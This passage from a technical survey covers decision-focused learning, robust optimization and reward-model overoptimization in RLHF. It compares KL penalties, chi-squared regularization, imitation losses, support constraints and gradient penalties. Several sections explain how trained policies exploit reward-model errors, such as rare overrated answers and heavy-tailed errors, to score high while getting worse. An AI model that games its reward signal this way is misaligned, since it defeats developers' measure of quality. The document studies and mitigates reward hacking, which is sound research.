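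With a well-specified model, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but the distribution of n times the regret differs between them. In large samples, separate estimation has the smallest regret, followed by integrated estimation and then plain empirical optimization. The ordering is by first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for any threshold, the regret of a better method is no more likely to exceed it than the regret of a worse one. Someone who particularly dislikes large regrets would therefore rank the methods the same way as someone who cares only about the average.

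The reason is again that regret near the best decision grows with the square of the error. With a single parameter θ whose true value is θ₀,

regret ≈ (h/2)(θ̂ − θ₀)²,

and the curvature h is the same for separate and integrated estimation. Whichever method estimates θ₀ more precisely has the lower regret. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples than maximum likelihood. Integrated estimation is just another way of estimating θ₀, and it discards information that doesn't affect the recorded costs.

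The bakery loses 3 for each missing loaf and 1 for each unsold one. Demand is normal with a known standard deviation of 10 and an unknown mean. The best quantity is the 75th percentile of demand, 6.7 loaves above the mean. Separate estimation adds 6.7 to the average recorded demand. Integrated estimation chooses the mean that would have led to the lowest cost on the recorded days, which amounts to baking the 75th percentile of the recorded demands. After 100 days, the quantity has a standard error of 1.0 loaf under separate estimation and about 1.36 under integrated estimation. The expected regret is 0.064 a day for separate estimation and 0.118 for integrated estimation, which would need nearly twice as many records to match that regret of 0.064.

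Integrated estimation and plain empirical optimization coincide here because there is one parameter and one decision. The difference between second and third place comes from pooling data across decisions. If a single parameter determined the demand for five kinds of bread, integrated estimation could pool the records of all five, while plain empirical optimization would set each quantity separately.

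The ranking of the methods reverses if the model is wrong. Suppose the true standard deviation is 20 but the bakery still models it as 10. The best quantity is 13.5 loaves above the mean, but separate estimation keeps adding only 6.7, which costs the bakery about 1.5 a day however long it keeps records. Integrated estimation settles on a mean that is 6.7 loaves too high, which offsets the error in the standard deviation, so the bakery bakes the right number. In general, plain empirical optimization reaches zero regret in the long run, and the long-run regret of integrated estimation is at most that of separate estimation.

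Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the theory on simulated inventory problems in which a shortage cost five times as much as a leftover. Average demand for product j was 3j, and the methods had to estimate the factor 3. The misspecified model assumed the wrong spread for most products. With five products and only 10 to 50 observations, the predicted ranking of the methods appeared in both the well-specified and misspecified versions. It also appeared when a capacity limit of 40 units was binding and when demand depended on observed features, although the problem with features needed more data. As the researchers moved the assumed spread away from the truth, the ranking gradually reversed, and the regret of the two model-based methods stopped falling as the sample grew.

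The same pattern appeared in a portfolio problem with two assets, where the objective was the expected return minus 0.7 times the variance. The correct model had to learn only the average returns. The misspecified model swapped the two assets' risks, so the riskier asset looked safer.

The theorem's ranking flips as soon as the model is wrong at all, which is awkward because every real model is slightly wrong. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) removes this abrupt flip by bounding the probability of large regrets in finite samples. The comparison then depends on how much worse the long-run decision is under separate estimation than under integrated estimation. If the gap is large, regret under separate estimation is almost certain to exceed any given threshold between the two methods' long-run regrets, while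 regret under integrated estimation is unlikely to exceed it. If the model is nearly right, separate estimation produces fewer very large regrets.

Suppose the true standard deviation in the bakery example is 11 instead of 10. With separate estimation, the bakery bakes 0.67 loaves too few on average. Integrated estimation has no such bias, but its variance is 1.86 times as high. According to the large-sample formulas, separate estimation has lower expected regret for about the first 230 days, and integrated estimation has lower expected regret after that.

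Elmachtoub and colleagues also describe a "double benefit" of integrated estimation under misspecification. Its long-run regret is no higher than that of separate estimation, and the next term in the regret formula, which governs how strongly sampling noise affects regret, is no larger either. The second benefit arises because integrated estimation converges to a θ where the cost is flat, so small estimation errors hardly matter. Separate estimation can converge to a θ where the cost is sloped and these errors matter more. Maximum likelihood has an advantage only in smaller terms, which decide the comparison only when the two methods are nearly equal on the first two.

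These results require a decision that responds smoothly to the estimate. The commuter's choice between two routes doesn't respond smoothly, and for such choices Hu, Kallus and Mao (2022) found an even larger advantage for separate estimation. Tan and colleagues summarize the finding as follows: separate estimation can make regret fall at a faster rate than integrated training if the model is well specified and near-ties between the best options are rare. A prediction error of e minutes changes the commuter's choice only if the two routes are within about e minutes of each other. If the chance of such a near-tie is proportional to e, and the resulting loss is at most about e, the average regret is proportional to e², so halving the prediction error cuts the regret to a quarter.

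Liu attributes the weakness of integrated training to the information it filters out. If driving times really followed a straight line, a record from a day of heavy rain would help locate the line and hence the switching point. Training on regret makes little use of that record, because the right choice on that day is obvious. When the model is wrong, the filtering helps because it keeps heavy-rain days from distorting predictions for moderate rain.

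Nobody can be sure which case applies. Elmachtoub and colleagues also caution that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, slightly wrong one does better on limited data. Severe misspecification is the more worrying possibility for a learned objective that someone will optimize hard, and in that case the results favour integrated estimation. But those results assume that the records come from the same distribution the decision will face.

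### Training through a cautious decision rule

Decision-focused learning and robust optimization deal with different problems, so combining them is natural. Tan and colleagues propose training the predictor through the same robust rule used to make the final decisions. The simplest approach is to train the predictor for an ordinary optimizer and then use it with a robust one, but they object that this trains the predictor for a rule nobody will use.

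Their rule chooses the decision z that minimizes

ŷ · z + (γ/2)‖z‖²,

where ŷ is the list of predicted costs. As γ varies, this gives the same range of decisions as protecting against every cost vector within some distance of ŷ. A larger γ corresponds to a larger distance. The penalty also makes z change continuously with ŷ, so training can follow the slope of the realized cost directly, which the ordinary rule does not allow.

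Suppose a courier firm can split its parcels between road and rail, with travel times of 24 and 30 minutes. The rule sends the fraction

½ + (predicted rail time − predicted road time)/(2γ)

by road, up to a maximum of 1. With γ = 20 and accurate predictions, 65% of parcels go by road and the average time is 26.1 minutes, 2.1 more than necessary. If the predicted road time is 43.2 minutes, as on the least-squares line, 17% still go by road. The average is then 29.0 minutes, instead of the 30 that would result from sending everything by rail.

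But training through the rule can undo the caution. Multiplying every predicted cost by ten has the same effect on the decision as dividing γ by ten. If the predictor can change its scale, as a linear one without regularization can, it can reach the same set of decision rules for every positive γ. Training on realized cost then picks whichever scale did best on the records. Unless something else limits the scale, the only hedging left is what would have lowered cost on those records. In the courier's case, training would exaggerate the difference between road and rail until every parcel went by road.

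The convex surrogate that Tan and colleagues developed for this problem fixes the scale of the predicted costs, but not at its true value. With unlimited data, its recommended form predicts costs that are twice the true averages. With predictions of 48 and 60 minutes and γ = 20, the courier sends 80% of parcels by road, for an average of 25.2 minutes. That is 1.2 minutes longer than sending everything by road, and more data would not remove the difference. If γ is at or below 12, the courier sends everything by road despite the doubled costs, and the regret disappears. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that the surrogate finds the best decisions as long as γ stays below a threshold that a linear program can compute.

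In their experiments on transportation and portfolio problems, the surrogate had the lowest or nearly the lowest regret throughout. Its advantage was clearest with few samples, many decision variables and strong misspecification, and it often came with less accurate predictions. The surrogate also beat the two-step method of adding robustness after training. Because both methods could use the same range of robust rules, the gap between them measures the value of training for the right rule. It doesn't show that a larger γ gives more protection against errors absent from the data.

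Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, ask whether the caution should go into the predictor or the decision. They consider inputs that may be wrong when the decision is made, such as regional weather data used for a particular wind farm. Their cautious predictor raises the predicted cost of each option by λ times the size of that option's regression coefficients. Their cautious decision rule keeps the original predictions and adds λ times the size of the decision vector to the total cost. For the courier, the cautious predictor adds the same amount to the predicted road time in all weather, and changes only that time because only it depends on rain. The cautious decision rule encourages splitting the parcels.

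Caunhye and colleagues derive conditions under which caution in the decision does better, but the guaranteed advantage comes from ties. When several decisions are equally good under the predictions, the loss counts the worst of them, and the robust rule avoids this by having a single answer. If the ordinary optimizer also has a single answer, the guaranteed advantage is zero. The calculation also assumes that the predictions carry no information about the true costs, and it compares the robust rule with a robust benchmark, which is easier to match. Caunhye and colleagues acknowledge that a lower loss on this measure is necessary but not sufficient for lower costs. Their experiments are more encouraging, showing consistent improvements over standard decision-focused training on a network flow problem, as well as more stable training.

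### Learning how much caution to apply

Both of these methods fix the amount of caution in advance. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a model to set it for each decision. A neural network takes recent market data and produces seven scenarios for the next day's returns and a radius for the ambiguity set around them. The portfolio rule then subtracts a penalty from the expected return, equal to the radius times the size of the portfolio vector, so a larger radius spreads the money more evenly.

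Guo first fitted the radius to the 90th percentile of the network's forecasting errors under similar conditions, then adjusted it to improve the resulting decisions, with a penalty for making it larger than necessary. The test used 20 large US stocks and the last 515 trading days of data up to June 2026.

| Portfolio | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
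| Equal holdings | 6.9% | 0.49 | 2.2% |
| Forecast without protection | −25.2% | −0.74 | 4.7% |
| DRO around past returns | 4.6% | 0.37 | 2.1% |
| DRO around forecasts, fixed radius | 27.5% | 1.34 | 2.7% |
| DRO around forecasts, learned radius | 26.3% | 1.30 | 2.6% |
| Learned radius, no decision-focused step | 26.2% | 1.30 | 2.6% |
| Learned radius, no fit to forecasting errors | −10.6% | −0.32 | 3.5% |

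The same kind of forecast that lost a quarter of the money per year without protection was very profitable with it. The learned radius was smaller on average than the fixed one (24 compared with 35), but the return and Sharpe ratio were slightly lower with it. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over two years of daily data is about 0.7, so the test can't show which radius performs better, and even the lead over equal holdings is uncertain.

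The last two rows are more relevant to this section. Leaving out the decision-focused step changed almost nothing, while leaving out the fit to past forecasting errors made the radius collapse to a small constant and turned the profit into a loss. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from measuring how wrong the forecasts had been. The final sets still contained the outcome only about 76% of the time instead of the intended 90%, which Guo attributes partly to the pressure for performance and small sets.

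A designer can also add caution by changing the average that training minimizes. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) trains the predictor to minimize tail regret, for example the average regret in the worst 10% of cases. This is a form of DRO, because the worst-10% average equals the highest average an opponent could reach by reweighting the records, if no record can count for more than ten times its usual share. The method smooths this reweighting and applies it within each batch of training examples, so that cases with a high surrogate loss count for more. After training, the predictor gives point predictions to an ordinary optimizer, and no decision requires solving a robust problem.

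Guarding against large regrets can lead to a different choice from guarding against bad outcomes. In one of their examples, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. Someone who wants to avoid long journeys picks A, because its worst 10% averages 30 minutes and B's averages 40. Someone who wants to avoid large regrets picks B, because its regret never exceeds 10 minutes, while taking A on a tunnel day wastes 25. Yet B takes 36.5 minutes on average, 6.5 more than A, and is slower on most days. Whether choosing B counts as caution depends on how much the commuter minds having missed the tunnel.

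Mandi and colleagues report substantially lower tail regret on knapsack, portfolio, routing and scheduling problems when some options have much longer tails than others, with no loss of performance in ordinary settings. They built some of the test data so that minimizing average regret and minimizing tail regret lead to different decisions. The method can only give more weight to bad cases that are in the records, so it does not reduce extrapolation error.

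### What carries over to RLHF

Standard RLHF uses separate estimation, because developers fit the reward model without considering the policy they will train on it. Since no reward model is exactly right, the results on misspecification seem to favor integrated estimation, in which developers would judge a reward model by the true quality of the policy it produces.

But reward model developers cannot compute that quality from their existing data. The bakery can evaluate any candidate model on old records, because once it knows a day's demand, it can work out what any quantity would have cost. A comparison between two answers, however, is not direct evidence about a third answer that a new policy would give. Developers would need fresh judgements for every candidate reward model, or a second reward model to stand in for the raters, and that second model would have errors of its own.

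The idea of concentrating accuracy where it affects the decision is easier to transfer. Liu recommends collecting data near the point where the best choice changes. In the tutorial's two-route example, that means sampling a quarter of the range of conditions instead of all of it. For a reward model, the corresponding data are comparisons among answers the current policy might plausibly give, especially those with similar scores. These answers change as training changes the policy, so one round of collection isn't enough. Fine-tuning a reward model on exploits that an adversary has found follows the same logic.

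A reward model fitted closely to one stage of training may fail at the next. Suppose the commuter can now also take a bus, which takes 15 minutes in any weather and is the best choice every day. The least-squares line chooses wrongly only on dry days, with an average regret of 1.25 minutes. Line B, which made perfect choices between the car and the train, chooses wrongly both on dry days and in light rain, and its average regret is 3 minutes. Its errors were harmless only while the options stayed the same, and in RLHF the options change because training keeps making new answers likely.

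Robust versions of decision-focused learning address a different kind of change in the data. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, consider a data centre that must reserve computing capacity for a language model before knowing how many requests will arrive. They point out that ordinary decision-focused training can do badly when demand patterns differ from the training data, and a KL ball around that data doesn't cover new patterns. Their method uses a diffusion model to generate difficult but realistic demand patterns and trains the predictor on them. In simulations it did better than standard DRO and data augmentation, both on average and in the worst case. Demand in this problem doesn't respond to the predictor's mistakes, whereas a policy in training moves towards the reward model's mistakes, so realistic variations on past data may not include the answers the policy learns to give.

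Exactly the same scaling problem arises here as in the courier example. The formula for the optimal policy uses the reward only as r/β, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. If developers trained the reward model on the quality of the resulting policy, and the model were free to change its scale, training could cancel any β they chose. Maximum likelihood prevents this by fitting the difference in reward between two answers to how often raters prefer one over the other. β is therefore a stable measure of caution when the reward is estimated separately, but not under integrated training unless developers fix the reward's scale in some other way.

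## Constraining the policy in RLHF: the KL penalty and its alternatives

A developer who fits the reward model separately still has to choose β. A larger β should protect against answers that the reward model scores too highly, but checking whether it does requires many human judgements of true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these judgements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a second reward model in place of human raters.

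### Quality against distance

This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They scored the results with the gold model.

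With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a reflects the early gains, and b reflects how quickly overoptimization sets in. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance at the peak and the gold reward there. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold rewards, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and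 it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Most of the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty. In the runs that added one, a larger β made the policy settle sooner, but every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance from the initial policy. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, and a developer could have reached the same gold reward by training without it and stopping at the right moment. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

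Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the starting policy even when β is zero. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with different models, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies exploited the training judge's errors to a similar degree at every weight, according to a stronger judge not used in training.

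Early stopping is useful if it comes before the gold reward peaks. In practice, developers have no gold reward with which to locate the peak, so choosing β is no easier than choosing when to stop.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain why quality falls. If the proxy reward equals a normally distributed gold reward plus such noise, the expected gold reward for a given proxy reward follows the shrinkage formula, as Gao and colleagues point out, and it rises with the proxy reward. Optimization would improve the answers less than the proxy indicates, but it would never make them worse. Since the answers did get worse, either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy's errors depend on which answers training favours. Theorists have studied both possibilities.

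### Why KL distance can understate the error

A reward model can be accurate on the reference policy's answers and badly wrong on those of the trained policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this risk with a coverage coefficient. For a single prompt it is

C(π) = Σ_y π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y),

the average, over the trained policy's answers, of how many times more likely each answer has become. It equals 1 if the policy has not changed.

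The coefficient limits how far the reward model can overrate a policy. Let e(y) be the error on response y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ_y π(y) · e(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y)) · e(y) ≤ √C(π) · ε.

Suppose training raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one half and scales the others down to make room. The KL divergence is only about 6.2, because it depends on the logarithm of the increase, but the coverage coefficient is 250,000. If ε is 0.01, the reward model could overrate this policy by as much as √250,000 × 0.01 = 5. This happens if it overrates the rare answer by 10 and scores everything else correctly. As in the earlier dose example, such an error hardly affects the average fit.

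Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,340 has the same KL divergence of 6.2, but its coverage coefficient is only about 670, so the same reward model could overrate it by at most 0.26. A developer who monitors only the KL divergence can't tell these two policies apart. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in practice. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, so they concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing methods.

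*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves the same kind of bound for many prompts, with a separate factor for prompts that differ from those in the comparison data. It also examines the effect of clipping. Training code estimates the KL divergence from the log-ratios of sampled answers, and engineers often clip extreme log-ratios to keep training stable. Clipping reduces the sampling noise, but it introduces a bias that more samples don't remove, and it stops the penalty from growing where coverage is worst. If the limit is 5, for example, an answer that has become 500,000 times more likely gets the same penalty as one that has become about 148 times more likely.

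Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that without protection against poor coverage, standard methods need comparisons that cover the whole space of prompts and responses to be sure of finding the best policy. Such coverage is infeasible for text because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. They propose either making reward estimates more cautious or collecting new comparisons during training.

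### Penalizing poor coverage directly

Huang and colleagues keep the caution in the decision but replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is equivalent to penalizing the coverage coefficient itself. The policy then maximizes

E_π[r̂] − β · C(π),

where r̂ is the estimated reward. The reason for this choice is that √C · ε is never more than β · C + ε²/(4β). The true reward of any policy is therefore at least

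E_π[r̂] − β · C(π) − ε²/(4β).

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen, just as a fixed safety margin wouldn't. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on the true reward, which is pessimism in the strict sense. The KL penalty gives no such bound, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can have a very large coverage coefficient.

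A guarantee follows in two steps. The chosen policy has at least as high a penalized reward as any other policy π*, and the reward model can underrate π* by at most √C(π*) · ε. The regret relative to π* is therefore at most

√C(π*) · ε + β · C(π*) + ε²/(4β).

The second term is the regret from too much caution, and the third is the regret from too little. The best β is ε/(2√C(π*)), which makes the total 2ε · √C(π*). If ε is 0.01 and π* always gives an answer that the reference policy gives a quarter of the time, C(π*) is 4 and the regret is at most 0.04. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million answer half the time, the bound is 10, which is useless. The method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, but not to find something better outside them. Setting β this way also requires knowing C(π*), and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose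 the ideal β from data.

### Merging the two stages

Their practical algorithm, χPO, is a modification of direct preference optimization (DPO), which, as mentioned earlier, needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem gives the reward of a response as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. In a comparison, both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes

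−log σ( β · log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − β · log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ),

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. Minimizing this loss over policies fits the reward and solves for the policy at the same time.

χPO replaces log z in this loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), and limits how large the difference between the two terms can get. The added z comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm has to stay, because a χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the rearrangement no longer works.

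DPO and χPO merge the estimate and the decision in code, but the two stages are still distinct. If the policy family corresponds to a family of reward functions, both methods fit the same reward function by maximum likelihood and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. By the test from the first section, χPO's extra caution therefore belongs to the decision stage.

The two conversions can give very different policies. If rewards span a range R, DPO's solution can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), while χPO's can multiply it by at most 1 + R/β. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and an estimated reward 1 point above all the others. With β = 0.05, DPO's solution produces it 99.8% of the time and χPO's produces it 18 times in a million. χPO's lower probability is a large benefit if the estimate is wrong and an equally large loss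 if it is right.

Huang and colleagues construct an example in which no value of β lets the KL penalty do as well as χPO. In one version, a prompt has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a standard answer, worth 0.5, 50% of the time and a poor answer, worth 0, 49% of the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time; one is worth 1 and the other 0. In 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears. The reward model then has no data on which one is good and may pick the wrong one.

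If it does, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. χPO with the same β gives the standard answer 93% of the time and averages 0.47. The KL penalty does best with β at about 0.2, but it still averages only 0.42, because a penalty strong enough to hold back the rare answer also preserves some of the poor common one. As the data grow and the rare answers become proportionally rarer, both methods approach the standard answer's 0.5, but the KL penalty does so more slowly, even with the best β.

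The experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters that summarizes Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred its summary to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
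| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and there the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings. Part of that is simply a stronger penalty, since the same β keeps χPO much closer to the reference policy. A developer who had tuned DPO well would have gained little. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers behind *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* report that they could not reproduce the χ² results. (They had trouble reproducing DPO's results on another dataset too, so the fault may not lie with χPO.)

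### Imitation as a form of pessimism

A simpler way to make DPO cautious is to add a loss for failing to imitate good answers in the data. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. The data contain one comparison, in which a rater preferred *a* to *b*. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of π(*b*) to π(*a*), so it is lowest when π(*b*) is zero, for any nonzero π(*a*). A policy that splits its probability equally between *a* and the untested response *c* therefore minimizes the loss, even if *c* is the worst of the three. Adding −log π(*a*) to the loss makes the policy choose *a* every time.

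Liu and colleagues derive this loss from a worst-case problem in which the policy maximizes its expected reward while an adversary chooses the reward function. The adversary minimizes the policy's expected reward plus a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly. Under certain conditions, the order in which the two choose doesn't matter, and the problem reduces to DPO's loss plus the imitation loss. They prove a regret bound that depends on coverage of the comparison policy alone, and in their experiments with 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss consistently did better than DPO.

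Huang and colleagues object that the proof needs the family of policies to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Language models don't satisfy this, and without it the guarantee fails. In the four-answer example, if neither rare answer appears in the data, the family contains two policies, one for each guess about which rare answer is good. Both give the standard answer with the same probability, and likewise the poor answer, so the imitation loss can't separate them and the policy is as reckless as before. If the family also contained a policy based on the average of the two reward functions, the imitation loss would select it, and with β = 0.1 that policy would give the standard answer 97% of the time.

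The objection applies to the guarantee and doesn't contradict the experiments. Imitation helps when the policy family contains a cautious policy that fits the comparisons equally well. Nobody has shown that this always holds for a particular language model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The χ² argument assumes that errors on the reference policy's answers are small on average, and the problem is which answers have large errors. A KL penalty can also fail because the largest errors are too large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the error is light-tailed, the optimal policy's true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no better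 than the starting model.

Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, and is independent of true quality. One in a trillion of the reference policy's answers then has an error above a million. Consider a policy that gives one of these answers on one prompt in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average reward is about 2,000 points higher, its KL divergence is only 0.02, and its average true quality is unchanged. No practical β would make the KL penalty outweigh that gain in reward. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

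The light-tailed case is easy to follow when the error is independent of quality under the reference policy. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by

exp((quality + error)/β) = exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β).

Because error and quality are independent, the factor exp(error/β) doesn't affect the distribution of quality. The trained policy is therefore as good as it would be with a perfect reward model, and lowering β can only improve it. This holds only if the average of exp(error/β) is finite. If the error has a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every β, and there is no optimal policy.

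Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimization method to search for the extreme scores of existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails. They caution that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could appear in future rewards. Gao and colleagues' measurements are also consistent with light tails, since the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as it would with normally distributed scores. No search can settle the question completely, because the answers that would decide it are the hardest to find. But any system that limits answer length has a highest possible score, so unlimited reward is an idealization.

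The KL penalty can be insufficient even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold reward would never have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In practice, independence fails because training finds answers that score well on some feature the reward model overrates, and that feature often makes the answers worse.

### Limiting the policy to familiar answers

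A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in every direction, including directions in which the reward model is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead try to mark out the region that the reward model knows. They train it to do a second job, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the answers it learned from. If it assigns a token no probability at that point, the token counts as unsupported. (A neural network never outputs exactly zero, so in practice this takes a cutoff.)

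During training, the method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens alone. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy then improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. "Best" means best according to the reward model, so the guarantee is only as good as the reward model's scores for responses made of supported tokens.

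They tested those scores on pairs of answers, one produced during training and one from the initial model. When the answer from training contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which answer was better 75.9% of the time, close to its accuracy on ordinary test data. When it contained an unsupported token, they agreed 58.1% of the time, not much better than chance. Unsupported tokens are therefore a useful warning sign, although the proxy still disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time when there were none.

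The main experiments used proxy reward models of three sizes to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The new method reached the highest gold reward with each proxy, and its gold reward kept rising throughout. PPO with no penalty, the KL penalty, and two methods based on several reward models mostly led to overoptimization. The KL penalty failed at distances from the starting policy that were shorter than those the new method reached safely, as one would expect if the reliable region extends much further in some directions than in others. A gold model again took the place of human raters, and its judgements are more consistent than people's. The method also doesn't help when a prompt is so unusual that the reward model can't identify any good response to it.

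This penalty depends on the response and the reward model's data but not on the policy being trained. Unlike the KL penalty, it could therefore be included in the reported score as part of the estimate under the earlier test.

### Removing the reference policy

Some engineers would like to avoid the reference policy, since it takes up memory and limits what the model can learn. The entropy bonus described earlier is a poor substitute because it pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all responses, and almost all possible strings of text are gibberish.

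*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports tests of this bonus on summarization with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every model overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus. At a learning rate ten times lower, the 1-billion model was stable, but it was just as stable without the bonus. The 2.8-billion model failed to improve on its starting point even at a rate twenty times lower. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it prevented overoptimization in the 1-billion model but not in the 2.8-billion one. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for the 2.8-billion model is hard to interpret.

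The researchers attribute the difference to what happens when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus is larger for answers the policy is less likely to give, so drifting into unusual text earns more reward. Methods without a reference policy can still work when they learn from a fixed set of comparisons, as in SimPO, a relative of DPO. In that setting, the policy never trains on its own new answers. SimPO's loss also includes a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, which seems to partly replace the reference policy.

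### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the shape of the reward to judge where it is reliable. If two answers are nearly the same, their true quality should be nearly the same. A reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one, so a policy sitting on a narrow peak of the reward is probably exploiting an error. Their method maximizes

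J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then prefers broad, flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters make little difference. The training code estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters. In one test this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

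The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with normal noise, which doesn't describe text. It also gives no protection against a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region. In experiments, however, Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew when the policy began to exploit the reward, and that the reward model was more accurate when the gradient was small.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, in which the current policy regularly replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the exact solution after i rounds is the same as for a single round with β/i. But in summarization tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, no fixed β that they tried matched the results with resets. Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to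 human-written ones from 62% to 78% for that model, and from 54% to 70% for a model half its size. They made no real difference to the best model, which stayed at about 82%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to long training between resets, which lets the policy settle on flatter maxima. If they are right, the exact solution is an incomplete guide to the effect of resets, because real training doesn't reach that solution and its result depends on the path it takes.

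The next table compares the methods across three kinds of reward. The first three rows give the percentage of answers that a GPT model preferred to reference answers. The rest give accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Parameters (billions) | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
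| Reward model | 3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rules | 0.5 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

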